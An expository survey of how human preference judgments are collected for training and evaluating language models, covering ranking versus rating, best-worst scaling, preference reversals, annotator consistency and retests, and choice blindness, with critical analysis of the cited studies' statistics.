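When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine outputs at a time to collect comparisons faster, then split the rankings into pairs. Before ranking the outputs, contractors rated each one from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The instructions encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, but the researchers dropped the tied pairs before training.

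At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting its training examples at the expense of new ones. Each output in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled pairs could adjust the model on the same text eight times, and this reward model already tended to overfit when it saw data more than once.

The solution was to process all the pairs from one prompt together. The reward model scored each output once, and training reused those scores for every pair, so nine outputs took nine scoring runs instead of a separate run for each of the 36 pairs. The reward model also predicted held-out preferences much better.

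Processing the pairs from each prompt together stopped the repetition, but the training formula still treated them as separate observations. It also averaged over them, so a ranking of nine outputs got the same weight as a ranking of four, even though the ranking of nine holds about three times as much information when the outputs are close in quality (see the table above).

### Best-worst scaling

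In best-worst scaling, annotators pick only the best and worst items in a set instead of ranking them all. If an annotator picks A as the best of four items and D as the worst, A beats B, C and D, while B and C both beat D. These two choices give the order of every pair except B and C, or five of the six pairs. An item's score is usually the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. An item that appears in eight sets and is picked as best in five and worst in one scores (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5.

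The main evidence for the method comes from *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017). Online workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one condition, twenty workers rated each term from −4 to 4. In the other, ten workers picked the most positive and most negative term in each set of four, and each term appeared in eight different sets. Both conditions produced 20 times as many annotations as terms, counting each rating or completed set as one annotation.

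Split-half reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. For N terms, best-worst scaling needed 3N annotations to reach 0.95, while ratings needed 10N. The advantage of best-worst scaling was largest when there were few annotations and when the phrases were complicated.

These budgets match the number of annotations but not the amount of reading. A rating covers one term and a best-worst annotation covers four, so 3N best-worst annotations show each term 12 times, compared with 10 times for the ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how reliable ratings would have been with as much reading as best-worst scaling.

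| Terms | Best-worst scaling | Ratings | Ratings with equal reading (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Phrases with a negation | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Phrases with a word such as "might" | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.45 |

*The first two columns of figures are split-half reliabilities with 10N annotations in each half. The estimates assume four times as many ratings.*

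On this estimate, best-worst scaling has no general advantage per term read. It is clearly better only for the 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", which seem hard to place on a scale but easier to compare with other phrases. Counting annotations may still be fair for single words, which take almost no time to read, but it would be misleading for chatbot answers. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much effort each format took. They also had no independent record of how positive a word is, so their experiment tests reliability but not validity.

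Researchers still use best-worst scaling for short texts. For *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), annotators made 718 best-worst judgments of four sentences each to score how intense the praise was. The choices of best and worst may not be equally reliable. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), two pairs of annotators agreed more on the worst text (kappas of 0.62 and 0.65) than on the best (0.56 and 0.51). The paper attributes this difference to the particular texts.

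### A cheaper scale for large collections

In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) used Amazon product reviews to look for a cheaper way to score large collections. They first built a reference order with iterated best-worst scaling, which works like a sorting algorithm. An annotator picks the best and worst of four reviews. Those two then appear with the other reviews, two at a time. The results divide the collection into top, middle and bottom groups, and the process repeats within each group. Three rounds give 27 ordered groups but cost about three times as much as one, because each round covers the whole collection.

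They then tested three direct scales on 100 of the reviews: a 7-point rating, a slider and a blank line on which people clicked. Each scale had a single-question version and a version that asked about positive and negative feelings separately, and each version received ten annotations per review. The single-question slider and 7-point rating both had an intraclass correlation of 0.74 for one annotator, and their averages both had a correlation of 0.881 with the reviewers' own star ratings. The slider was the fastest of the six, and one person's slider scores matched the best-worst order more closely than one person's scores on the other scales. Han and colleagues therefore recommend a simple slider.

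*Baby Bear* shows that a slider can produce an order similar to that from best-worst scaling for less money, at least for reviews that range from one star to five and are easy to tell apart. This does not overturn the 2017 result, because *Baby Bear* used best-worst scaling as a standard for judging the other scales and did not compare its reliability with that of sliders on an equal budget.

Best-worst scaling may not save work. Han and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Glenn and colleagues in which it took about 4.5 times as long as assigning items to categories. If the same ratio held for word sentiment, the 3N best-worst annotations would take as long as 13.5N ratings, more than the 10N ratings they matched.

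Dialogue was harder to score. When workers used the slider to judge replies in conversations, their scores correlated only about 0.3 with one another. The researchers did not try best-worst scaling on these replies, which resemble chatbot answers more than product reviews do.

### When most items have no fault

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found that the better format can depend on which quality annotators are judging. They ran separate studies for coherence and repetition, using 100 news articles that each had one reference summary and four summaries from AI systems of the time. Some annotators rated the summaries from 1 to 7, and others ranked the five from best to worst without ties.

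| | Ranking | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Coherence, split-half reliability of system scores | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Repetition, agreement between annotators (alpha) | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Repetition, split-half reliability of system scores | 0.91 | 0.95 |

For coherence, ranking also gave more reliable results for the same working time. For repetition, ranking was less efficient at first but caught up as the budget grew, because it took less work.

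The difference came from how common the fault was. Coherence varied from summary to summary, but most ratings for repetition were a 7, meaning no repetition. Suppose four of five summaries are clean and one repeats itself. Two annotators who notice the fault will both rank that summary last, so they agree on four of the ten pairs. The other six pairs are between clean summaries, and if the annotators order those at random, they will agree on three on average. Their rankings then match on 70% of pairs, although they hold the same opinion of every summary. If all five summaries are clean, the rankings match on 50%.

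Forced rankings produce more noise when faults are rare. If one answer in twenty contains a privacy leak, 77% of random sets of five contain none, and a forced ranking for privacy in those sets is pure noise. Allowing ties removes this noise because annotators can rank all the clean answers equally. But a five-way tie doesn't show whether all the answers are safe or all of them leak, because comparisons only rank answers relative to each other.

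Dependence between judgments also affects comparisons of whole systems, because an annotator who likes one system's style will favour it across articles. Steen and Markert fitted a model to their ratings and used it to simulate studies in which the same three annotators judged equally good systems on all 100 articles. Standard significance tests, which treat every judgment as independent, found a difference in about 40% of the simulations instead of the intended 5%. Using more annotators helps, as does using a statistical model that accounts for each person's preferences. Steen and Markert also found that, for ranking systems, it is better to collect one judgment per summary on more summaries than several judgments per summary on fewer.

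### How many long answers people can handle

Ranking saves reading only if annotators still remember the first answer when they reach the last. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options, but that advice comes from general research on memory, not from work on long texts.

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), choosing between two long responses took 419 seconds on average. At that pace, nine responses would take about half an hour, before any rereading. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), annotators who saw translations side by side agreed most on the shortest passages, but agreement did not fall steadily as passages grew longer.

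In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts read three AI-written reports on a scientific question and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Each ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, which cost about $25 at the average pay of $31 an hour. A ranking of three reports implies three pairwise comparisons, but if the reports are close in quality, these give at most as much information as 2.3 independent comparisons. The experts agreed on 55.0% of judgments, compared with the 71.4% that Lv and colleagues found for pairs of reports. This gap does not show that ranking three reports is less reliable, because the two studies used different reports and allowing ties reduces raw agreement.

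*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the number of items shown at once. Professional translators judged English-to-Japanese translations from nine AI systems and a human, seeing one, two, three or four at a time. They marked errors and scored each translation from 0% to 100% rather than ranking them, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing translations together.

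| Translations shown together | Time per passage | Average gap between two annotators' scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 20.0 points | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 19.0 points | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 17.0 points | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 19.0 points | 1.6 |

*Times and errors are per passage of each translation.*

The translators were fastest and most consistent when they judged three translations at a time. Part of the 31% reduction in time may reflect less thorough work, because they also marked fewer errors, and the time per marked error fell by only 13%. Scores dropped very slightly when a stronger translation was on the screen. Two translators said they could handle at most two translations at once, three said three, and one said four.

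Judging by these figures, long rankings may not be worth the extra strain. Under the Plackett-Luce model, ranking four close answers gives more information per answer read than ranking three, but this gain disappears if people's errors grow by 11%. In Zouhar and colleagues' data, the gap between annotators' scores grew by 12% from three translations to four. That increase is uncertain, and rankings may behave differently from scores. However, the passages were at most about 120 words long, and the strain could be greater with chatbot answers, many of which are much longer.

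## Do ratings and comparisons reveal the same preferences?

Ratings and comparisons can both be noisy and still favor the same answer on average. It is a more serious problem if the form of the question changes which answer people prefer, because collecting more judgments won't resolve that conflict.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that the form of a question can reverse a preference. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal expected winnings. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet they would rather play. Later they saw each bet alone and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

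In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet over it. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random error is an unlikely explanation. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but reproduced it.

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by anchoring on the amount they could win, $16 for the long shot and $4 for the safe bet, and then adjusting too little for the odds. A broader explanation, called compatibility, is that people give more weight to an attribute when it is in the same units as their response. Prices and winnings are both in dollars, so naming a price draws attention to the winnings. In 1990, Slovic, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested the causes and attributed about two thirds of reversals to overpricing of the long shot alone,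 and only about a tenth to circular preferences.

Choosing may also distort preferences. According to the prominence account, people who must choose put extra weight on the attribute they consider most important, because it gives them an easy reason for the choice.

Another explanation is that people judge options differently when they see them together. In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people to price two used music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition, the other with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered $24 if it was the intact one and $20 if it was the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a dictionary with 20,000, but a torn cover is easy to judge on its own.

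Chatbot answers could produce the same effect. An annotator who rates one answer alone may notice that it ignores an instruction but not that it leaves out a detail. The missing detail becomes obvious next to a fuller answer.

### Rating and comparing the same chatbot answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover looked for conflicts between ratings and comparisons in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Workers on Mechanical Turk judged 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. They either rated single answers from 1 to 7 or compared the two answers in a pair, with "equal" as a third option. Both groups received the same guidance to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. Four people judged each item in each format, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three.

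The researchers then converted the ratings into choices and checked them against the direct comparisons. The two formats gave different results for 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged 42,000 pairs in both formats, the results differed for 58%.

| Human judgments, share of all pairs | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
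| Ratings favour answer 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings favour answer 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons comes from ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs. Both produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners matched in 66% of those, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. For GPT-3.5, both formats produced a winner in 23.2% of pairs, and the winners matched in 62% of those.

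Some of the ties reflect the procedure more than anyone's opinion. The ratings tied in 41% of pairs, so the researchers probably rounded average human ratings to whole numbers, as they did when measuring agreement between people. Averages of 4.7 and 5.3 would then both become 5. GPT-3.5 could not call a tie when comparing answers. The researchers asked it about each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded "equal" if its choice changed. The 47% of its comparisons recorded as "equal" are therefore cases where its choice depended on the order of the answers.

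### How much of the conflict is noise

People also disagree when they all use the same format. Bansal and colleagues reported 62.7% agreement among annotators who compared pairs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 40.6% agreement between formats because the scoring rules differ. For the 62.7%, the researchers compared one person's choice with the majority of three others and gave half a point when only one side was a tie, whereas they gave such cases zero for the 40.6%.

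| | Ties must match exactly | Half a point for a one-sided tie |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings against comparisons | 40.6% | 63.1% |
| Comparisons against comparisons | about 41% to 45% | 62.7% |

*The 63.1% follows from the previous table. The range assumes that single annotators called ties about as often as the majority of three did.*

Under either rule, switching format makes little difference. The cross-format figure still has a slight advantage, because it compares three people's ratings with three people's choices, while the 62.7% compares one person with three. The Spearman-Brown formula suggests that two groups of three people, all comparing, would score about 67%. Changing the format would then lower the score by about four points, which is too little to distinguish from zero with 500 pairs. On this rough estimate, ordinary noise accounts for about nine tenths of the inconsistency, and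 possibly all of it.

Noise could also explain the disagreements on pairs where both formats named a winner. If each format independently picked the better answer 78% of the time, the two would agree on 66% of pairs even though they measured the same preference. That accuracy is realistic, since the majority vote of three annotators in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* matched the researchers 77% of the time. Even the same person often chooses differently when asked again, as in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

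The study also cannot show that anyone reversed a preference, because 13 of its 26 annotators gave ratings and the other 13 made comparisons. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, the same person chose one bet but priced the other higher. In this study, a conflict between ratings and comparisons may only mean that the two groups had different tastes.

These results don't show that the formats measure the same thing. Because ties earn half points, unrelated judgments would score about 56% here, so 63% is a weak result in both rows. Exact agreement between the formats is also low after correction for chance, with a kappa of 0.11. People judged these answers so inconsistently that a moderate effect of format could go undetected.

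Bansal and colleagues' other results fit the noise explanation. When both formats produced a winner, the average gap between ratings was 1.58 points if the formats agreed and 1.28 if they disagreed. People making comparisons also disagreed more with one another on pairs where the formats conflicted. Both patterns would appear if close pairs were harder to judge.

In a further test, annotators rated both answers side by side. These ratings disagreed with the separate ratings on 58% of pairs, almost the same share as when people chose between the answers. Both sets of ratings used a scale from 1 to 7, so the disagreement did not depend on switching from numbers to choices. Seeing the answers together might have changed people's standards, as it did with the dictionaries, but noise would produce the same result. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers would have had to collect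 the separate ratings twice and check how often the two sets disagreed.

### Do annotators attend to different things?

Bansal and colleagues also asked annotators to explain their judgments of 50 pairs. According to the abstract of *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators rate denser answers higher but prefer accurate ones when they compare. The published example shows the opposite. The task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under strict rules, and neither answer followed them. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the denser one, one of them because the other was "kind of boring in comparison". The raters gave the denser answer 2 and the other 4, and complained about broken rules such as the word limit.

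In another example, the task was to explain what *Age of Empires* is, using a supplied passage about the video games. All three people who compared the answers preferred one that mostly copied the passage to a real summary, because the copied one contained more information. The raters scored the copied answer 4 and the summary 5, and one of them objected to the copying.

Both examples fit the idea that people rating an answer check it against the instructions, while people comparing answers notice which one offers more. But the examples are selected cases with three people per judgment, and different people explained the ratings and the choices. They suggest how format could change a preference but do not show how often it does.

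### Does evaluation favour models trained in the same format?

The researchers also trained one reward model on 24,600 ratings of Alpaca-7B's answers and another on 46,500 comparisons, all supplied by GPT-3.5. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca-7B wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. People then judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, comparing some and rating others.

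Bansal and colleagues concluded that evaluation in a given format favours the reward model trained in that format. When people compared answers, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% when a rating-trained reward model picked its answers, and 45.1% when a comparison-trained one did. When people rated answers instead, the gain was 5 points with the rating-trained reward model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained one.

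The human results are too imprecise to support this claim on their own. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, and the difference between two has a margin of about six. The comparison-trained model's lead of 5.9 points under comparisons is borderline, and its deficit of 0.7 points under ratings could easily be chance. The claim depends on how much the lead changes between formats, which is 6.6 points. The margin on that change is about eight points if the four win rates are independent, but it may be somewhat smaller because all four used the same prompts.

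The researchers repeated the experiment in several ways, with GPT-3.5 as the judge.

| Experiment | Judge | Lead under comparisons | Lead under ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | People | +5.9 | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| Smaller reward model (RoBERTa-Large) | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 | 9.1 |
| Same, with ratings converted to choices before training | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 | 6.3 |
| Alpaca-7B retrained on the picked answers | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 | 2.3 |

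*Lead of the comparison-trained model over the rating-trained one, in percentage points.*

All four results are in the same direction, which makes a small effect plausible. The third row also rules out a difference in training formula as the explanation, because both reward models there learned from choices with the same formula. But the four results are not independent, because the second and third rows share one comparison-trained model and all four experiments used the same GPT-3.5 feedback for training.

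GPT-3.5 is also a poor independent judge in this case. A reward model trained on its ratings learns any bias specific to how GPT-3.5 rates, such as scoring a certain phrase too highly, and GPT-3.5 then applies the same bias when it rates the results. This would produce the pattern even if people's preferences did not depend on format. The human test avoids this problem, but it is the only one of its kind.

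The result does not show that comparisons train better models for the same money either. The comparisons cost $600 and the ratings $150.

The safest way to choose between two models is to evaluate them with both ratings and comparisons. If the winner changes, the lead was probably too small to rely on, or the models differ in something that only one format reveals. In Wolfert and Kucherenko's gesture study, the two formats led to the same conclusions.

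### A formal test on older data

In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) developed a test of whether two sets of comparisons come from the same underlying probabilities. They applied it to data from six of Shah and colleagues' Mechanical Turk tasks, with 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from ratings.

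For each pair of items, the test measures how much the win rates differ between the two formats, without assuming the Bradley-Terry model or any other. To estimate how much they would differ by chance, the researchers pooled the judgments for each pair and randomly reassigned them to the two formats many times. For all six tasks combined, the probability of a difference as large as the observed one arising by chance was 0.003.

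| Task | p-value |
|---|---|
| Ages from photographs | 0.001 |
| Product taglines | 0.083 |
| Relevance of search results | 0.187 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 0.514 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.657 |
| Distances between cities | 0.75 |

Only the photographs show a clear difference. Combining the other five p-values with Fisher's method, a standard way to pool separate tests, gives about 0.35, so those tasks provide no real evidence that format matters. Rastogi and colleagues noted that the three lowest values came from the more subjective tasks, among which they counted guessing ages, but six tasks are too few to establish that pattern.

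The test detects any difference in win rates, including one caused by noise, so a significant result also does not mean that people prefer different things in the two formats. For the photographs, Shah and colleagues reported accuracy rates of 87% for direct comparisons and 83% for comparisons derived from ratings. If the older person wins at those rates, the probabilities differ, but the same person wins more often in both formats.

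### Repeating the test with stronger models

Later studies have repeated the check with AI judges, and ties still strongly affect the results. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found in *TrustJudge* that 5-point scores conflicted with direct comparisons in 23% to 37% of pairs for four models, counting mismatched ties as conflicts. To reduce these conflicts, they used a 100-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, conflicts fell from 23.3% to 14.9%, so coarse scores seem to have caused more than a third of that model's conflicts.

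*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) shows how much the measured agreement between ratings and comparisons depends on the treatment of ties. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave a strictly higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred in only 50.1% of pairs. Counting equal scores as agreement raised the figure to 92.6%. The model scored the other answer higher in the remaining 7.4%.

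In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how often a judge's comparisons contradict each other, which Bansal and colleagues had not done. They tested 13 models as judges on easy pairs, written by models of very different ability, and on hard pairs, written by a single model. The table shows two of the strongest judges, both 2025 models.

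| Judge | Pairs | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | Scores and comparisons disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Easy | 7.2% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Hard | 25.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Easy | 14.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | Hard | 43.6% | 58.5% |

Switching between ratings and comparisons caused more disagreement for these judges than reversing the order of each pair. Equal scores probably account for much of the extra disagreement on hard pairs, since two unrelated sets of choices without ties would disagree only half the time.

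Feng and colleagues think the models' criteria change depending on which answers they are comparing. When a model first wrote one set of criteria for each question and applied it to every pair, its verdicts changed with the order of the answers 16.1% less often. This supports the idea that the options shown affect which attributes count, though the experiment involved only comparisons.

The study also measured how consistently people made comparisons. Two graduate students who saw the same pair in opposite orders, and spent seven to ten minutes on each comparison, disagreed on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. With judges this consistent, a human version of Bansal and colleagues' experiment would be much more likely to detect a real effect of format.

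Conflicts on close pairs may not matter much if the aim is to rank models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that account for most reported inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking.

The clearest evidence that question format affects AI judges comes from questions about prices, as in the original experiments with bets. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six language models a description of someone's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They asked for the most this person would pay for a single item, and for how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

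Suppose a model's answers imply that the person would pay up to $300 for flight A, which costs $200, and up to $260 for flight B, which costs $180. A is then worth $100 more than its price and B $80 more, so the person should prefer A, and B would have to be $20 cheaper to match it. If the model instead answers that B would match A if it cost $10 more, that answer implies the person prefers B.

Ford and colleagues asked each question repeatedly and compared the averages to separate random variation from a lasting effect of the question. They found large, persistent inconsistencies in all three domains, particularly between the two kinds of question. At least one kind must therefore misstate the person's preferences, but the test cannot show which. The same approach would work with human annotators if enough of them answered in each format.

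## Would the same person give the same answer again?

Ford and colleagues asked each model the same question many times, so they could separate random variation from a lasting effect of the question. This check is rarely possible for people in preference datasets, since an annotator usually judges each item only once.

### What a second answer adds

Suppose two annotators pick the same answer in 68% of comparisons. They may have firm but different tastes, or they may have the same tastes and often make mistakes. Asking them the same questions again shows which. They will nearly always repeat their first choices if their tastes differ, but if they are making mistakes, they will agree with their own earlier answers no more often than with each other. Hiring more annotators does not help, because under either explanation we would expect any new pair to agree 68% of the time.

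We can divide the variation in judgments into a shared part (quality that everyone recognises), a personal part (one person's lasting view of an item) and noise that changes from one occasion to the next. Then

agreement between people = shared part

agreement with oneself = shared part + personal part

When people choose between two options and each is chosen half the time, kappa between people measures the share of variation they have in common, and kappa for one person's repeated judgments measures that share plus the part due to personal preference. If the first is 0.4 and the second is 0.6, 40% of the variation is shared, 20% is personal and 40% is noise.

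The personal part includes more than taste, because people also repeat their lasting biases, such as a liking for long answers.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who rated how similar two AI answers were in meaning agreed poorly with one another (an alpha of 0.329). Yet each person's ratings were stable when the same pair came back later in reverse order, so much of the disagreement came from consistent differences between people. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), by contrast, annotators scored how subjective texts were, and two of them later rescored a subset on which no pair of annotators had first correlated above 0.24. Their new scores correlated 0.678 with each other, more than either annotator's did with their own earlier scores. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers had picked many of the texts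 for the disagreement they caused.

Retests have their own biases. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that repeating a task can make annotators careless or tired, which makes them look less consistent than they are. If the second round comes too soon, they look more consistent than they are because they remember their first answers.

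### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political question at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion to report. Researchers call the answers such people give non-attitudes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that results change sharply when a survey offers "I don't know". Annotators who are forced to choose between two chatbot answers don't have that option.

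Another problem, which the psychologist Paul Slovic described in 1995, is that people often have no ranking in mind and construct a preference when asked, from whatever they notice at that moment. This is one explanation for preference reversals. Hoeffler and Ariely give the example of an expectant parent shopping for a first stroller, who notices that some are heavy and others light. He could prefer a heavy one because he infers that it is more stable, or a light one because he infers that it is easier to steer. An annotator might likewise notice the headings in the long ibuprofen answer on Monday and its false sentence on Thursday.

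Constructed preferences can still be useful for training. If someone picks A over B in 75% of settings, Ghafouri and colleagues consider this a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. If someone has a non-attitude, there is no preference to learn, even if researchers repeat the question many times.

Retests also miss differences in interpretation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Each can repeat their own earlier answers on every retest, even though the two are judging different things.

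### Scores that moved by 15 points or more

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets with scales that run to 100: PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were. The researchers used a text-similarity model to find similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 near-identical pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 similar pairs in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent.

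Neither percentage is a retest rate. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, nearly all had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 also came from the same model. In the other 71 pairs, the person scored two different answers, which may have deserved different scores. A robustness check on a far larger pool of PRISM pairs found about 55% inconsistent, whether the prompts were loosely similar or identical. This suggests that differences between prompts caused few of the inconsistencies, but it does not show whether the rest came from unstable preferences or from differences between the answers.

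Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice. The 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to score higher, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of animal cruelty. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, 106 of the 240 gaps went in the expected direction, so they are not evidence of inconsistency.

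The remaining three pairs are a better test because each made the same request in different words. In these, 29% of the gaps exceeded 15 points and 17% exceeded 30. Gaps above 30 occurred 5% of the time for a harmless question about executives' education and 24% of the time for a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the two versions of the reactor request 100 and 0. Such gaps show sensitivity to wording, though an annotator could have a good reason to find one version more alarming.

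The only true retests in the analysis are 44 cases from PRISM in which a person gave inconsistent scores to exact repeats of a reply. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled view. These shares are not prevalence rates, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. We also can't calculate how often people contradict themselves without knowing how many exact repeats received similar scores.

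The categories also depend heavily on the researchers' judgment of the content. They looked for non-attitudes where they could imagine no plausible reason for a preference, so they put all 18 greetings and similar exchanges in that category. PRISM's participants scored answers during whole conversations, so some of the changes may reflect earlier parts of the conversation.

### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

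Ghafouri and colleagues also measured how much each PluriHarms annotator's scores varied within themes such as privacy and self-harm. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. The researchers conclude that inconsistency tends to lower harm scores rather than average out.

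The link may have other explanations. Someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to vary, so severe annotators can look consistent just because the scale ends at 100. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. And if lenient annotators hold a real minority view, filtering them out discards that view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

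### Objections and replies

Ghafouri and colleagues respond to six objections. One is that statistical models with separate parameters for each annotator and item could account for the inconsistency. They reply that such models treat all inconsistency as the same noise in different amounts, although a judgment should be dropped if the annotator has no real opinion, and a question should be rewritten if it is ambiguous. Another objection is that errors average out over many judgments. They reply that errors caused by wording do not, because people who read the same wording tend to make the same error.

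Both replies are correct in principle, but their importance depends on how common these problems are. The researchers concede much of the objection that the effects may be too rare to matter. They consider both the prevalence of these effects and their influence on trained models open questions.

Inattention is the simplest alternative explanation for inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues argue against it because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks and judged clear items consistently, and because it varied with content and wording. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a platform could not screen it out by recruiting different people. But people who pass an attention check can still lose attention later. One annotator scored an answer that merely repeated the user's prompt 47 on one occasion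 and 1 on another, which looks like a lapse.

To limit cost, the researchers suggest repeating only a small subset of items, though nobody knows how small it can be. The last objection is that human preferences will matter less as models learn from tasks that computers can check. The researchers accept that this may happen but point out that safety training, personalisation and evaluation still depend on human judgment.

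### Ten people, three days later

The small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is closer to ordinary preference collection. Participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. The ten people who returned after three days could not see their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
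|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The researchers then tested their models only on "much better" judgments, because these seemed more consistent. That is plausible, but the 15-point difference in consistency has a margin of error of about 22 points. Raters could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as failing to repeat their judgment, so guessing would have scored below 50%.

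Ignoring ties, an overall 68% rate of giving the same answer twice fits two different explanations. People might have noisy preferences, with a settled favourite in every pair that they choose 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Or they might have firm preferences about 36% of pairs and non-attitudes about the rest, where they choose at random (0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68). A third round would not distinguish the two, because both predict that people make the same choice all three times in 52% of pairs.

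In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people faced the same pairwise moral choices more than once, and they were less consistent in controversial scenarios. In the first of its two studies, average stability fell below 90% for only one scenario. In the second, people who took longer over a choice were slightly less likely to repeat it (a correlation of −0.16). People therefore seem to change their answers mostly when the choice is difficult, and they can be much more consistent than 68%.

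### When people defend a choice they did not make

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether annotators would notice if their choices were reversed. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers from the helpful and harmless data of Bai and colleagues. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the worker's selection, and asked the worker to justify choosing it. In four of those ten cases, the page showed the answer the worker had rejected.

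Workers failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. Of the 50 workers, 39 reported none of their four swaps. The result resembles earlier findings on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has changed. In the original experiment, people picked the more attractive of two faces and missed 87% of swaps.

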